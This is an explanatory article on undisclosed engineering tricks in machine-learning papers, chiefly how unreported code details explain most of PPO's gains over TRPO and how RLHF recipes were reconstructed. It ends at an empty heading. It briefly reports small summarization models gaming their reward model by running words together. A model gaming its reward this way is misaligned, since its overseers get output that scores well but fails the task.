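# Undisclosed engineering tricks in machine-learning papers and their effect on reproducibility

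## What a machine-learning paper reports and what it can leave out

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most papers in the field claim that a new method scores higher on some test than earlier methods. The score depends on the method, but also on dozens of practical choices, such as how the authors prepared the data, how long they searched for good settings and which of several runs they reported. An undisclosed trick is a practical choice that materially changes a result but that the paper's text leaves out. Researchers who rebuild the method without the trick tend to get a worse score, and readers who trust the paper credit the improvement to the wrong cause.

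### How authors arrive at a score

In an invented example, a team wants a program that names the species of bird in a photograph. It has a dataset of 10,000 photographs, each labeled with the correct species, and splits them into three sets. The model learns from the training set of 6,000. The team compares settings on the validation set of 2,000 and holds back the last 2,000, the test set, to measure final performance. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives these same proportions as an example of usual practice. Even the split involves chance, because photographs are assigned to the sets at random.

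The model is a mathematical function with a great many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The program takes a batch of photographs, usually between 10 and 1,000 according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, predicts a species for each, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A procedure called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. The optimizer is the rule that uses this information to change the weights, and the learning rate sets how big each change is. The program repeats these steps with new batches for thousands of rounds.

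The learning rate is a hyperparameter: a setting that the team chooses before training, whereas the model learns its weights from the data. The batch size is another, and so is the number of layers in the network. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so the team trains many versions and keeps the settings that do best on the validation set. This search is called tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, put the whole pipeline on one line:

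ĥ = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

Here S is the combined training and validation data, HOpt is the hyperparameter search, Opt is the training run that uses the hyperparameters found, and ĥ is the finished model. A paper that describes Opt in detail but omits HOpt leaves out one of the two steps that produced ĥ.

A model's weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so different seeds give different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which compared ways of training a language model, kept the data, recipe and number of steps the same and changed only the seed, to see how much results varied by chance. It compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Bouthillier and colleagues conclude that a score is one draw of a random variable. On the tasks they tested, the spread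 from arbitrary choices and sampling noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

During training, the team saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. At the end, it should pick one by validation score and only then run it on the test set to measure the metric, the share of birds it names correctly. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways of spoiling this stage: looking at the test set to decide when to stop training, and keeping the best checkpoint out of several training attempts.

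An accuracy of 83.5% means little on its own, so the team compares its method with a baseline, the existing method that the new one is supposed to beat. The team may also run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and retrains the model to measure what that component contributed. An ablation can only test the components the team thought to remove, so it can miss an important one that the team considered routine.

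### Running the old code and writing new code

A second team can check the bird result in two ways. Reproduction means obtaining the result again with the authors' code and data. Independent reimplementation means obtaining it with new code written from the paper, without using the authors' code.

When a paper leaves out a trick, it matters a lot whether a second team reproduces the result by running the original code or reimplements the method from the paper. If the original code is complete, it includes the trick whether or not anybody notices, so a reproduction can succeed even when the paper's explanation of the result is wrong. A reimplementation includes only what the second team read in the paper and what they guessed. When reproduction works and reimplementation fails, one likely reason is that the code includes something the paper leaves out.

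Authors use these words differently, and a reader who moves between papers has to check each time. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), writing new code for somebody else's method counts as "replicability". So far, so good. But Victoria Stodden, in a passage that appears in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), reserves "replicability" for regenerating results from the authors' own code and data, which is nearly the opposite. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results hold up, exchanged its own definitions of the two words in 2020, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records. There is a third scheme in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In that scheme new code on the same data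 makes a result "robust", and "replicable" means that the result survives a change of data. (The same programme introduced a reproducibility checklist, a form on which authors state what their submission reports and where.)

### Four kinds of omission

The bird team can fail to tell its readers something in four ways.

| Omission | Invented example | Would the released code show it? |
|---|---|---|
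| No mention anywhere | The team averages the model's answers over ten crops of each test photograph and leaves this step out of both the paper and the code. | No |
| Only in an appendix or in the code | The main text credits a new layer; the code also raises the learning rate slowly over the first 500 batches. | Yes, to someone who reads it closely |
| Text and code conflict | The paper gives a learning rate of 0.001; the code uses 0.0003. | Yes, to someone who compares the two |
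| Trick for the new method only | The team tries 200 settings for its own method and runs the baseline on its default settings. | Only if the team also releases its tuning records |

When a paper omits a trick entirely, the reader has nothing to find. The ten crops are an example of test-time augmentation, in which the model answers several altered copies of the same test item and the team combines the answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that in their experience researchers sometimes use it to reach the top of a benchmark, barely mention it in the paper and leave it out of the released code. Many omissions are harmless, though, and an omission hides a trick only when the missing detail materially changes the result. For example, programmers routinely add a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and a paper doesn't need to mention this.

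A detail in an appendix is technically disclosed, but it belongs in the table because the effect on most readers is similar to leaving it out. They see one explanation for the gain in the main text and miss a competing one in the appendix, where few of them look. Researchers call a change to an algorithm a code-level optimization if it appears only in the implementation or if the authors mention it as a minor detail.

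A paper-code discrepancy is a conflict between what a paper says was done and what its released code does. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) uses the term more broadly, also counting critical components that appear only in the code and steps in the paper that are missing from the code. It excludes bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper. According to the paper, discrepancies can arise innocently when different people write the paper and the code, when someone simplifies the text for readability, or when a late change to the code is never added to the manuscript.

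An unfair baseline can make a result misleading even when the paper fully discloses the new method. Suppose a baseline scores 80.0% and a team's new layer raises that to 80.5%. Warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, adds 3 points with or without the layer. If the team uses warmup only for its own method, it will compare 83.5% with 80.0% and report a gain of 3.5 points, although the layer adds only 0.5. An ablation that removed the layer and kept warmup would have shown this, because accuracy would have dropped only to 83.0%.

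### Why an omission is not the same as fraud

US federal rules define research misconduct narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), which covers work funded by the US Public Health Service, excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, uses the same three categories. Forgetting to mention that a model was tested on ten crops of each image would not seem to be misconduct under these rules, because no number was invented or altered.

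An omission can still amount to falsification, which includes "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented", in the federal wording that Northern Kentucky University (NKU) reprints. If the bird team deleted the photographs that its model got wrong and presented the remaining score as accuracy on the whole test set, that would fit this definition. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that they have seen difficult samples excluded at test time, though they do not say how the exclusions were described. Reporting the best of many seeds as if it were typical falls somewhere between an ordinary omission and falsification. Under the federal guidance, investigators ask whether a researcher's practices match the accepted practices of the field, and whether most of the errors pushed the data toward the hypothesis. On the first question, researchers have a fairly strong defence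 if everybody in their field leaves out implementation details.

Authors commonly leave details out of their papers. In The Orange Duck's *Why Can't I Reproduce Their Results?* (2020), a computer-graphics researcher describes choosing between a precise account that few people can follow and a looser one that most can, and admits to favouring the looser one. The researcher expects readers to fill in the less important details themselves, which works as long as the author knows which details those are.

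### How an undisclosed trick looks to a replicator

Someone who tries to obtain a published result again, by either route, is a replicator. A simple model helps to describe what a replicator sees. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, wrote it down for a test of how well AI coding agents can rerun published experiments:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score the replicator measures, and μ is the expected score, the average over endless faithful repetitions of the experiment. D is the shift caused by departing from the experiment, and ε is random variation, which averages to zero. The published score is a single draw with its own random variation, so it can differ from μ.

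Wang and colleagues define μ by the setup that a paper states, so a replicator who follows the paper exactly has D = 0 by definition, and any gap comes from the original authors' departure from their own description. For undisclosed tricks, it is more convenient to define μ by the procedure that the original authors actually ran. The gap is the same size under either definition, but a replicator who follows the paper exactly, and therefore leaves out the trick, now has a nonzero D.

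With the slow start, the bird classifier's expected accuracy is μ = 83.5%. The replicator does not know about the slow start, so the replicator's version has an expected accuracy of 80.5%, and D = −3.0 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the replicator's average over n seeds has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, and its typical distance from μ (the root mean square) is √(D² + 1.5²/n).

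| Seeds averaged | Random part (standard error) | Shift D | Typical distance from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −3.0 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −3.0 | 3.09 |
| 25 | 0.30 | −3.0 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 0.15 | −3.0 | 3.00 |

Using a hundred times as much computing to run more seeds removes almost all of ε, the random variation between runs, but does not change D, the gap caused by the missing ingredient. The extra seeds can still show that something is missing. A replicator who runs one seed and gets 82.0% is one standard deviation below the paper's 83.5% and one above the 80.5% expected without the ingredient, and so cannot tell bad luck from a missing ingredient. After 25 seeds, the average will be close to 80.5%, give or take 0.3 points. Bad luck is then no longer a believable explanation, but the replicator still doesn't know what the ingredient is.

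The shift D also differs from one replicator to the next. If ten teams fill the same gap in a paper with ten different guesses, their scores will scatter more widely than the seeds alone would explain. Wang and colleagues write the average squared error as the sum of the square of the average shift, the variance of the shifts, and the variance of ε.

Selecting the best run also produces a shift, even when the replicator has all the code. Suppose the bird team ran five seeds and published the best result without saying so. The best of five such runs is on average about 1.7 points above the mean, so a replicator who reports an average will fall about 1.7 points short. This shortfall is D, although it looks like luck, because picking the best run was part of the real procedure.

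Unfortunately, the model cannot be used to infer the cause of a given D. A D of zero does not prove that the replicator did what the authors did, since two different procedures can have the same expected score. Nor does a large negative D prove that the authors hid anything. The Orange Duck's first answer to a student whose reimplementation fails is that the student's code has a bug, and that research code with a bug often runs anyway and gives a broken result instead of crashing. If the bug only lowers the score, its effect looks the same as that of a missing trick. To tell the two apart, somebody has to obtain a working version and switch off its details one at a time.

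## Reinforcement learning: when the unreported details caused the improvement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, switched off details in the code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to see which ones mattered. PPO, an OpenAI algorithm, scored higher than its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and its designers credited a new formula. Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the gain came from small changes in the code, which the PPO paper mentioned in passing or not at all.

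### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a number called a reward after each action. It learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often test agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose tasks include Hopper (a one-legged robot that must hop forward), Walker2d (a two-legged robot that must walk forward), HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The score is the total reward in one attempt, called an episode.

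The agent's policy, written π_θ(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A neural network computes the policy, and θ stands for the network's weights. Policy-gradient methods let the agent act for a while, work out which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjust θ to make those actions more likely. The simplest version estimates the adjustment as

ĝ = Ê_t[∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Â_t]

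s_t and a_t are the state and action at timestep t, and Ê_t is the average over all timesteps in a batch. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a_t more likely. Â_t is the estimated advantage, which is how much more reward the action brought than the agent usually gets from that state. If the hopper usually collects 10 points from some position, and leaning forward brought 12, leaning forward has an advantage of +2. An action with a negative advantage becomes less likely. To estimate the usual reward, the program trains a second network, the value network, which predicts future reward from each state.

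Unlike the bird photographs in the earlier example, an agent's data depends on how well the agent is doing, because the agent produces the data by acting. Each batch describes what happened under the old policy, so after a large update the agent may reach states that the batch hardly covers. If the update is bad, the hopper falls over at once and the next batch consists mostly of falls, so the agent has little to learn from.

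### TRPO's limit and PPO's clipping

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by limiting how much the policy can change in one update. TRPO solves the following problem each time:

maximize Ê_t[r_t(θ) · Â_t] subject to Ê_t[KL(π_old(· | s_t), π_θ(· | s_t))] ≤ δ

The ratio r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t) compares the new policy with the old one that collected the batch. A ratio of 1 means the action is as likely as before, and 1.5 means it is 50% more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. δ is the limit on this divergence, and the policies that satisfy it form the "trust region", where the old batch can still be used to evaluate the new policy reliably.

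The limit is loosely based on a theorem. Schulman and colleagues proved that a new policy does at least as well as a certain estimate minus C times the largest KL in any state, where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)². A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, C is 39,600 times A_max, and a penalty that large would allow only tiny steps. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit and the largest KL with the average KL. They explain both changes in the paper, so readers know that the guarantee does not strictly cover the practical algorithm.

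TRPO is also costly to compute, because it needs information about the curvature of the KL constraint as well as its slope. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the constraint and changed what the program maximizes:

L^CLIP(θ) = Ê_t[min(r_t(θ) · Â_t, clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t)]

The setting ε (unrelated to the random variation that had the same symbol earlier) is typically 0.2, so the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 and the update has already raised its ratio to 1.5. The unclipped product is 3.0, the clipped one is 2.4, and the formula takes the smaller. Raising the ratio further would not increase the formula's value, so the formula stops pushing the ratio up. Now suppose the advantage is −2 and the ratio has still risen to 1.5. The products are −3.0 and −2.4, and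 the formula takes −3.0. Lowering the ratio would increase this value, so the formula still pushes the ratio back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version that penalized KL instead scored 0.74, and a version with neither scored −0.39. PPO then beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the tasks. These results don't show that clipping caused PPO's advantage over TRPO, because the ablation compared different objectives and could not measure the effect of anything else that the PPO code contained and the TRPO code lacked.

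### Nine changes in the code

OpenAI had released PPO's code in a library called Baselines. Engstrom and colleagues read it and found nine code-level optimizations:

1. **Value-function clipping.** The paper trains the value network to minimize the squared error (V − V_targ)², where V is the prediction and V_targ the target. The code computes this error a second time with V held within ε of its previous value, and uses the larger of the two errors. This could stop the predictions, on which every advantage depends, from jumping about.
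2. **Reward scaling.** The code keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. Some tasks pay out much larger rewards than others, and scaling makes it easier for one learning rate to suit them all.
3. **Orthogonal initialization and layer scaling.** The starting weights of each layer form a matrix whose rows or columns are at right angles, which helps signals keep their size as they pass through the network. The code also multiplies each layer by its own factor. If the last layer starts very small, an untrained robot makes small movements instead of lurching about.
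4. **Learning-rate annealing.** On some tasks the code gradually lowers the learning rate of Adam, a widely used optimizer. Large early steps speed up learning, and small late steps are less likely to ruin a good policy.
5. **Reward clipping.** The code cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, so that one freak reward cannot dominate an update.
6. **Observation normalization.** A robot's state mixes quantities such as joint angles and speeds. The code rescales each to have mean zero and variance one, so that large numbers do not drown out small ones.
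7. **Observation clipping.** The code cuts off the rescaled observations too, usually at −10 and 10, which protects the network from extreme readings.
8. **Tanh activations.** Between layers, the networks apply the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps the signals bounded.
9. **Global gradient clipping.** If the combined gradient of all the weights is longer than 0.5, the code shrinks it to 0.5, so that one odd batch cannot cause a huge update.

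The PPO paper reports some of the nine, such as the use of tanh in the networks. It conflicts with the code on value-function clipping, because it gives the plain squared error for the value network while the code uses a clipped version.

Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to test every combination of only four PPO implementation details: reward scaling, initialization, learning-rate annealing and value-function clipping. They trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d with each of the 16 combinations, searched for the best learning rate for each, and ran five seeds. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward. Value-function clipping did not have a large effect.

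### How much of the gain belongs to clipping

To separate the formula from the details, Engstrom and colleagues ran each algorithm both ways. PPO-M (for "minimal") is PPO with clipping but without the code-level optimizations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them added. They trained at least 80 agents for each score. The results on Hopper were:

| | Without the details | With the details | Gain from the details |
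|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2043 | 2466 | +423 |
| PPO | 2142 | 2513 | +371 |
| Gain from PPO's formula | +99 | +47 | |

The published version of TRPO scores 2043 and that of PPO scores 2513, a gain of 470 points. If we change the formula first and then add the details, the formula adds 99 points and the details add 371. If we add the details first, they add 423 points and the formula adds 47. Averaged over the two orders, the formula accounts for 73 points (16%) and the details for 397 (84%). Even the 73 points are doubtful, because the 95% confidence intervals of PPO and TRPO+ (TRPO with the details) overlap, and so do those of TRPO and PPO-M (PPO without the details).

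(Engstrom and colleagues summarize the same scores with an "average algorithmic improvement" of 99 and an "average code-level improvement" of 421. Despite the names, each is the larger of two differences and not an average, and the scores as printed give 423 for the latter.)

The same averaging on all three tasks gives:

| Task | TRPO | PPO | Total gain | Credit to the formula | Credit to the details |
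|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2043 | 2513 | 470 | 73 | 397 |
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3292 | 501 | 93 | 408 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 806 | 220 | −68 | 288 |

Results on some tasks differ from the averages. On Walker2d, PPO's formula scored 56 points below TRPO's without the details and 242 above it with them, so clipping seems to help there only together with the details. On Humanoid, TRPO+ scored 1030 and PPO scored 806, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO+, while PPO had to use the fixed combination from Baselines. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule for changing its KL limit during training. The comparison of PPO with PPO-M does not have this problem, and there the details added 371 points on Hopper, 557 on Walker2d and 132 on Humanoid.

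### What keeps the policy from changing too much

Clipping was meant to keep each new policy close to the old one, but Engstrom and colleagues argue that the formula cannot guarantee this. At the start of every update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping does not affect the first step. The size of that step depends on the optimizer and on how steep the objective is. If the step raises the ratio of a good action above 1.2, the formula stops pushing the ratio up but does not pull it back.

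Their measurements on Humanoid fit this argument. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the 1 + ε bound in both PPO and PPO-M, yet the average KL stayed within the 0.07 limit that TRPO enforces by design. In PPO-M the KL tended to rise throughout training, whereas in PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both use the same clipping formula, so the difference must come from the other implementation details. Annealing is a plausible cause, since it shrinks the steps late in training, but Engstrom and colleagues did not isolate a single component. They concluded more generally that the optimizer and the auxiliary details have a large effect on how far the policy moves, although the PPO paper presents clipping as the mechanism that limits this movement.

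Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping by setting ε to 10³², then tuned the remaining settings, including which details to use. This version beat PPO-M, which keeps the clipping but lacks the details, on all three tasks. It scored 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, compared with 2513 and 806 for full PPO, and both differences are within the margin of error. They see little difference overall, but this slightly understates the gap on Walker2d, where the version without clipping scored 2867 to PPO's 3292 and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

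### Was clipping useless?

The same experiments suggest that PPO's formula did contribute something. Without the details, PPO-M scored about as well as TRPO (a little higher on Hopper and Humanoid, a little lower on Walker2d) and avoided TRPO's heavy computation. Matching TRPO with less computation is a real contribution, and it was one of the goals of PPO's designers.

Clipping probably also makes tuning easier. In the PPO paper, the version without clipping used the same learning rate as the other versions and scored only −0.39. Engstrom and colleagues got good results without clipping, but the learning rates they found by search were five to seven and a half times lower than PPO's. A low learning rate can apparently do much of what clipping does, but it has to be found by tuning.

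*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of PPO's formula against other formulas. The researchers wrote one program in which they could vary more than 50 design choices, and checked that with PPO's settings it roughly matched PPO's published scores. They then sorted the choices into eight groups, randomly varied one group at a time, and trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from trying 20 random settings.

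PPO's formula did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task. Andrychowicz and colleagues take this as evidence that limiting how much the policy changes is crucial. The result is good evidence for clipping, but they did not include TRPO in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether TRPO or PPO is better. They also started from settings close to PPO's defaults, which may have favored PPO.

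Their results for the nine details are more mixed than the phrase "code-level optimizations" would suggest:

| Detail | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value-function clipping | No clear benefit | Hurt at every threshold |
| Reward scaling | Needed for the highest reward | Tested only a related step, normalizing the value targets: crucial on two tasks, harmful on Walker2d |
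| Initialization and layer scaling | Needed for the highest reward | General scheme mattered little; a smaller last policy layer alone added 66% on Humanoid |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for the highest reward | Very small gains, except 15% on the Ant task |
| Reward clipping | Not tested separately | Not reported |
| Observation normalization | Not tested separately | Crucial on every task but Hopper |
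| Observation clipping | Not tested separately | Little evidence of benefit |
| Tanh activations | Not tested separately | Best of the activations tested |
| Global gradient clipping | Not tested separately | Small benefit |

The 66% gain on Humanoid came from a choice that, as Andrychowicz and colleagues remark, papers rarely mention. PPO's code includes value-function clipping, by contrast, but PPO may perform better without it.

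In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) challenge the importance of limiting how much each update changes the policy. They gave the value network more updates per batch and left the policy formula plain, and their version matched or beat PPO on all the standard robot tasks. They argue that TRPO and PPO do well largely because both already train the value network more than the plain method does. This result may be compatible with the apparently contrary finding of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who suspect that the plain formula failed because it cannot cope with repeated passes over the same data. Extra updates to the value network alone would not cause that problem.

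Many of the details in PPO's code also work with other policy-gradient methods, so a TRPO user who had known about them could have had 423 of the 470 points on Hopper without clipping. When the statistics blog post *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* discussed these details, a commenter asked why a relevant detail should not be part of the algorithm. On that view, PPO is everything in OpenAI's code, and PPO did beat TRPO. This is a reasonable way to use the name, but it doesn't mean that clipping caused most of the improvement. The evidence supports the conclusion that PPO's designers had a useful idea, and that the field credited it with gains that mostly came from the other details.

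### Different programs under the same name

Researchers had reason before 2020 to suspect that a new method's improvement could depend on which code they used for the older method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public versions of TRPO on the same tasks, with the same settings and five seeds each. On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored 1939, the version in the rllab library scored 834, and the version in OpenAI Baselines, which the PPO paper had used, scored 205. PPO scored 2201 in the same experiments, so its lead over TRPO was 262 points against the original code and 1996 against the Baselines version. On Hopper, though, the Baselines version did best of the three.

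Henderson and colleagues also showed that chance alone can produce large differences in results. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a single striking split is limited evidence. Still, the comparison reflected common practice, since every reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). Their main recommendation was that authors report all hyperparameters and implementation details, for the baselines as well as the new method.

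The full list of PPO's details is much longer than nine. Costa Huang and four co-authors compiled it in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), published in the blog track of ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. Thirteen apply to any task, nine to Atari video games, nine to robot control, five to networks with a memory and one to a special kind of action. Huang and colleagues wrote new code that included the details and checked it against OpenAI's code until the scores matched closely.

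Some of the 37 details are impossible to guess from the paper. The Adam optimizer has a small constant that prevents division by zero. PPO's code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, and the paper does not mention it. The code for Atari games presses the "fire" button at the start of games that need it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knows where that step came from. Huang and colleagues also think the code handles episodes that hit the time limit incorrectly. They copied this behavior anyway because they wanted to reproduce PPO's results, not improve them.

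Even "the original code" is ambiguous, because OpenAI revised its PPO program several times. The post on the ICLR Blog Track reports that on the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored 274.8 in the 2017 paper, 114.26 in a benchmark of a 2018 version, and about 409 in Huang and colleagues' own runs of the final 2020 version. A replicator who runs a different version of OpenAI's code can therefore miss the published score by a wide margin, even though the algorithm's description hasn't changed.

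Most researchers take PPO from a library, and they tend to assume that one library's version is as good as another's. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that relied on this assumption. They tested it on five popular versions of PPO with the same hyperparameters, training five agents with each version on each of 56 Atari games, for 1,400 runs in total. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

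Even the three good versions differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the code and found three differences, one of which mattered. Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two because it ran the games with a different library, which had a longer default time limit. On the game Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, against 0.88 million and 0.95 million for the others. With the same time limit and no change to the learning algorithm, its average fell to 0.85 million. This fix removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then found two more differences that might explain the other six.

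The poor results of the other two versions are harder to interpret. Tianshou's developers traced their library's results to a misleading code example in their own repository. Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have configured RLlib wrongly. Either way, a researcher who makes the same mistake when using one of these libraries as a baseline will publish a comparison with a badly weakened PPO.

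Hundal and colleagues tested whether the choice of library could change a paper's conclusions by repeating three experiments from an earlier study of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The earlier study had recommended a network size, reward scale and batch size for DDPG on HalfCheetah. With a different library's DDPG, the recommended batch size still performed best, but the recommended network size and reward scale were no better than some of the alternatives. Three experiments on one task are a small sample, and this is a fairly mild case of missing information because the earlier study had described its settings and code carefully.

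By 2026, textbooks covered PPO's dependence on its implementation details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says PPO is popular because it is simple enough to implement and stable enough to train, and part of its PPO chapter covers "practical implementation details that matter". *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that PPO is simpler than TRPO but still complicated to implement. Researchers who now use related methods to train language models also have to work out which tricks matter. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) cites the PPO findings in a study of which published methods are included in the code that people use for that training.

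Similar problems occur outside the learning algorithm. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five recurring faults in simulations where agents learn to manage electric vehicle charging. The faults are in the reward function, the environment model and the state encoding, and they can bias comparisons between algorithms without causing an error message.

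Some authors now report much more than the PPO paper did. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) has an appendix that describes the design choices behind each algorithm, including PPO, and how the code differs from earlier codebases. *ZeroCode* (2026), which uses PPO to construct error-correcting codes, lists its training settings, gives its gradient-clipping threshold (0.5), and names the exact version of the library that supplied PPO (Stable-Baselines3 Contrib 2.7.1). A reader who installs that version also gets the details the paper leaves out.

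## Language models: rebuilding training recipes that were not published

Engstrom and colleagues could find PPO's unreported details because OpenAI had released the code, but companies that train large language models rarely release their training code and data. They usually publish a technical report and sometimes the finished model. To reproduce the work, outsiders have to guess the missing parts of the recipe, train a model, and see how far it falls short of the original.

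### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result, called a base model, can write fluently but often continues a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further.

One way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on answers that people wrote. Next they ask people which of two answers is better, and use the replies to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. For each pair of answers, training lowers the loss

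−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the answer people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In the third step, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model of the first step.

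Developers of "reasoning" models also train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model writes out a long solution, and the program compares the final answer with the known one. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one, so this method needs no reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to it in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on written answers.

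### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to reproduce that work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). Costa Huang, the lead researcher, had earlier compiled PPO's 37 details. The team chose summarization because summaries are short and fairly easy to judge. OpenAI had released data, some code and a finished model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the team had much more information than someone trying to rebuild a recent commercial model. They still needed 25 implementation details, and some of those were guesses.

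Several of the details concern how the model learns to stop writing. Training examples differ in length, so programmers pad the short ones with tokens that the loss ignores. Programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding. The loss then also ignores the real end of each summary, and the trained model often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens for the two purposes, and their final models learned to stop.

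The end-of-text token also matters in the reinforcement-learning step. The reward model learns only from the score at that token, so its score for a summary without one is meaningless. The program therefore gives every such summary a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had done the same, partly because OpenAI's released model always stopped within 48 tokens and partly because an earlier project had used the rule.

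OpenAI did report how it normalized rewards. It shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores of a newly trained reward model can be centered anywhere. Without the shift, ordinary summaries could score about −5, and under the −1 rule a model would then do better by never stopping.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, interferes with PPO. PPO relies on the ratio between the new and old policies being exactly 1 at the start of each update. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, so the ratios are wrong from the start. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three steps.

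Huang and colleagues also found an apparent discrepancy between OpenAI's paper and code. In the paper, the last layer of the reward model starts with random values drawn from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network, whereas the code uses 1/√(d + 1). They call this a minor typo in the paper. It may not be an error, because the second number in this notation often means the variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1).

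The reconstruction reproduced OpenAI's finding that larger models write better summaries. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs of the smallest model earned high rewards by running words together without spaces, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues published these failed runs along with the others. They used four seeds for each model size and a single learning rate throughout.

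A small, optional choice can easily change the main result. Some earlier code divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues did this, the judge liked the summaries less. But the summaries were also shorter, and at equal length they did about equally well with or without the division.

### DAPO and the missing 17 points

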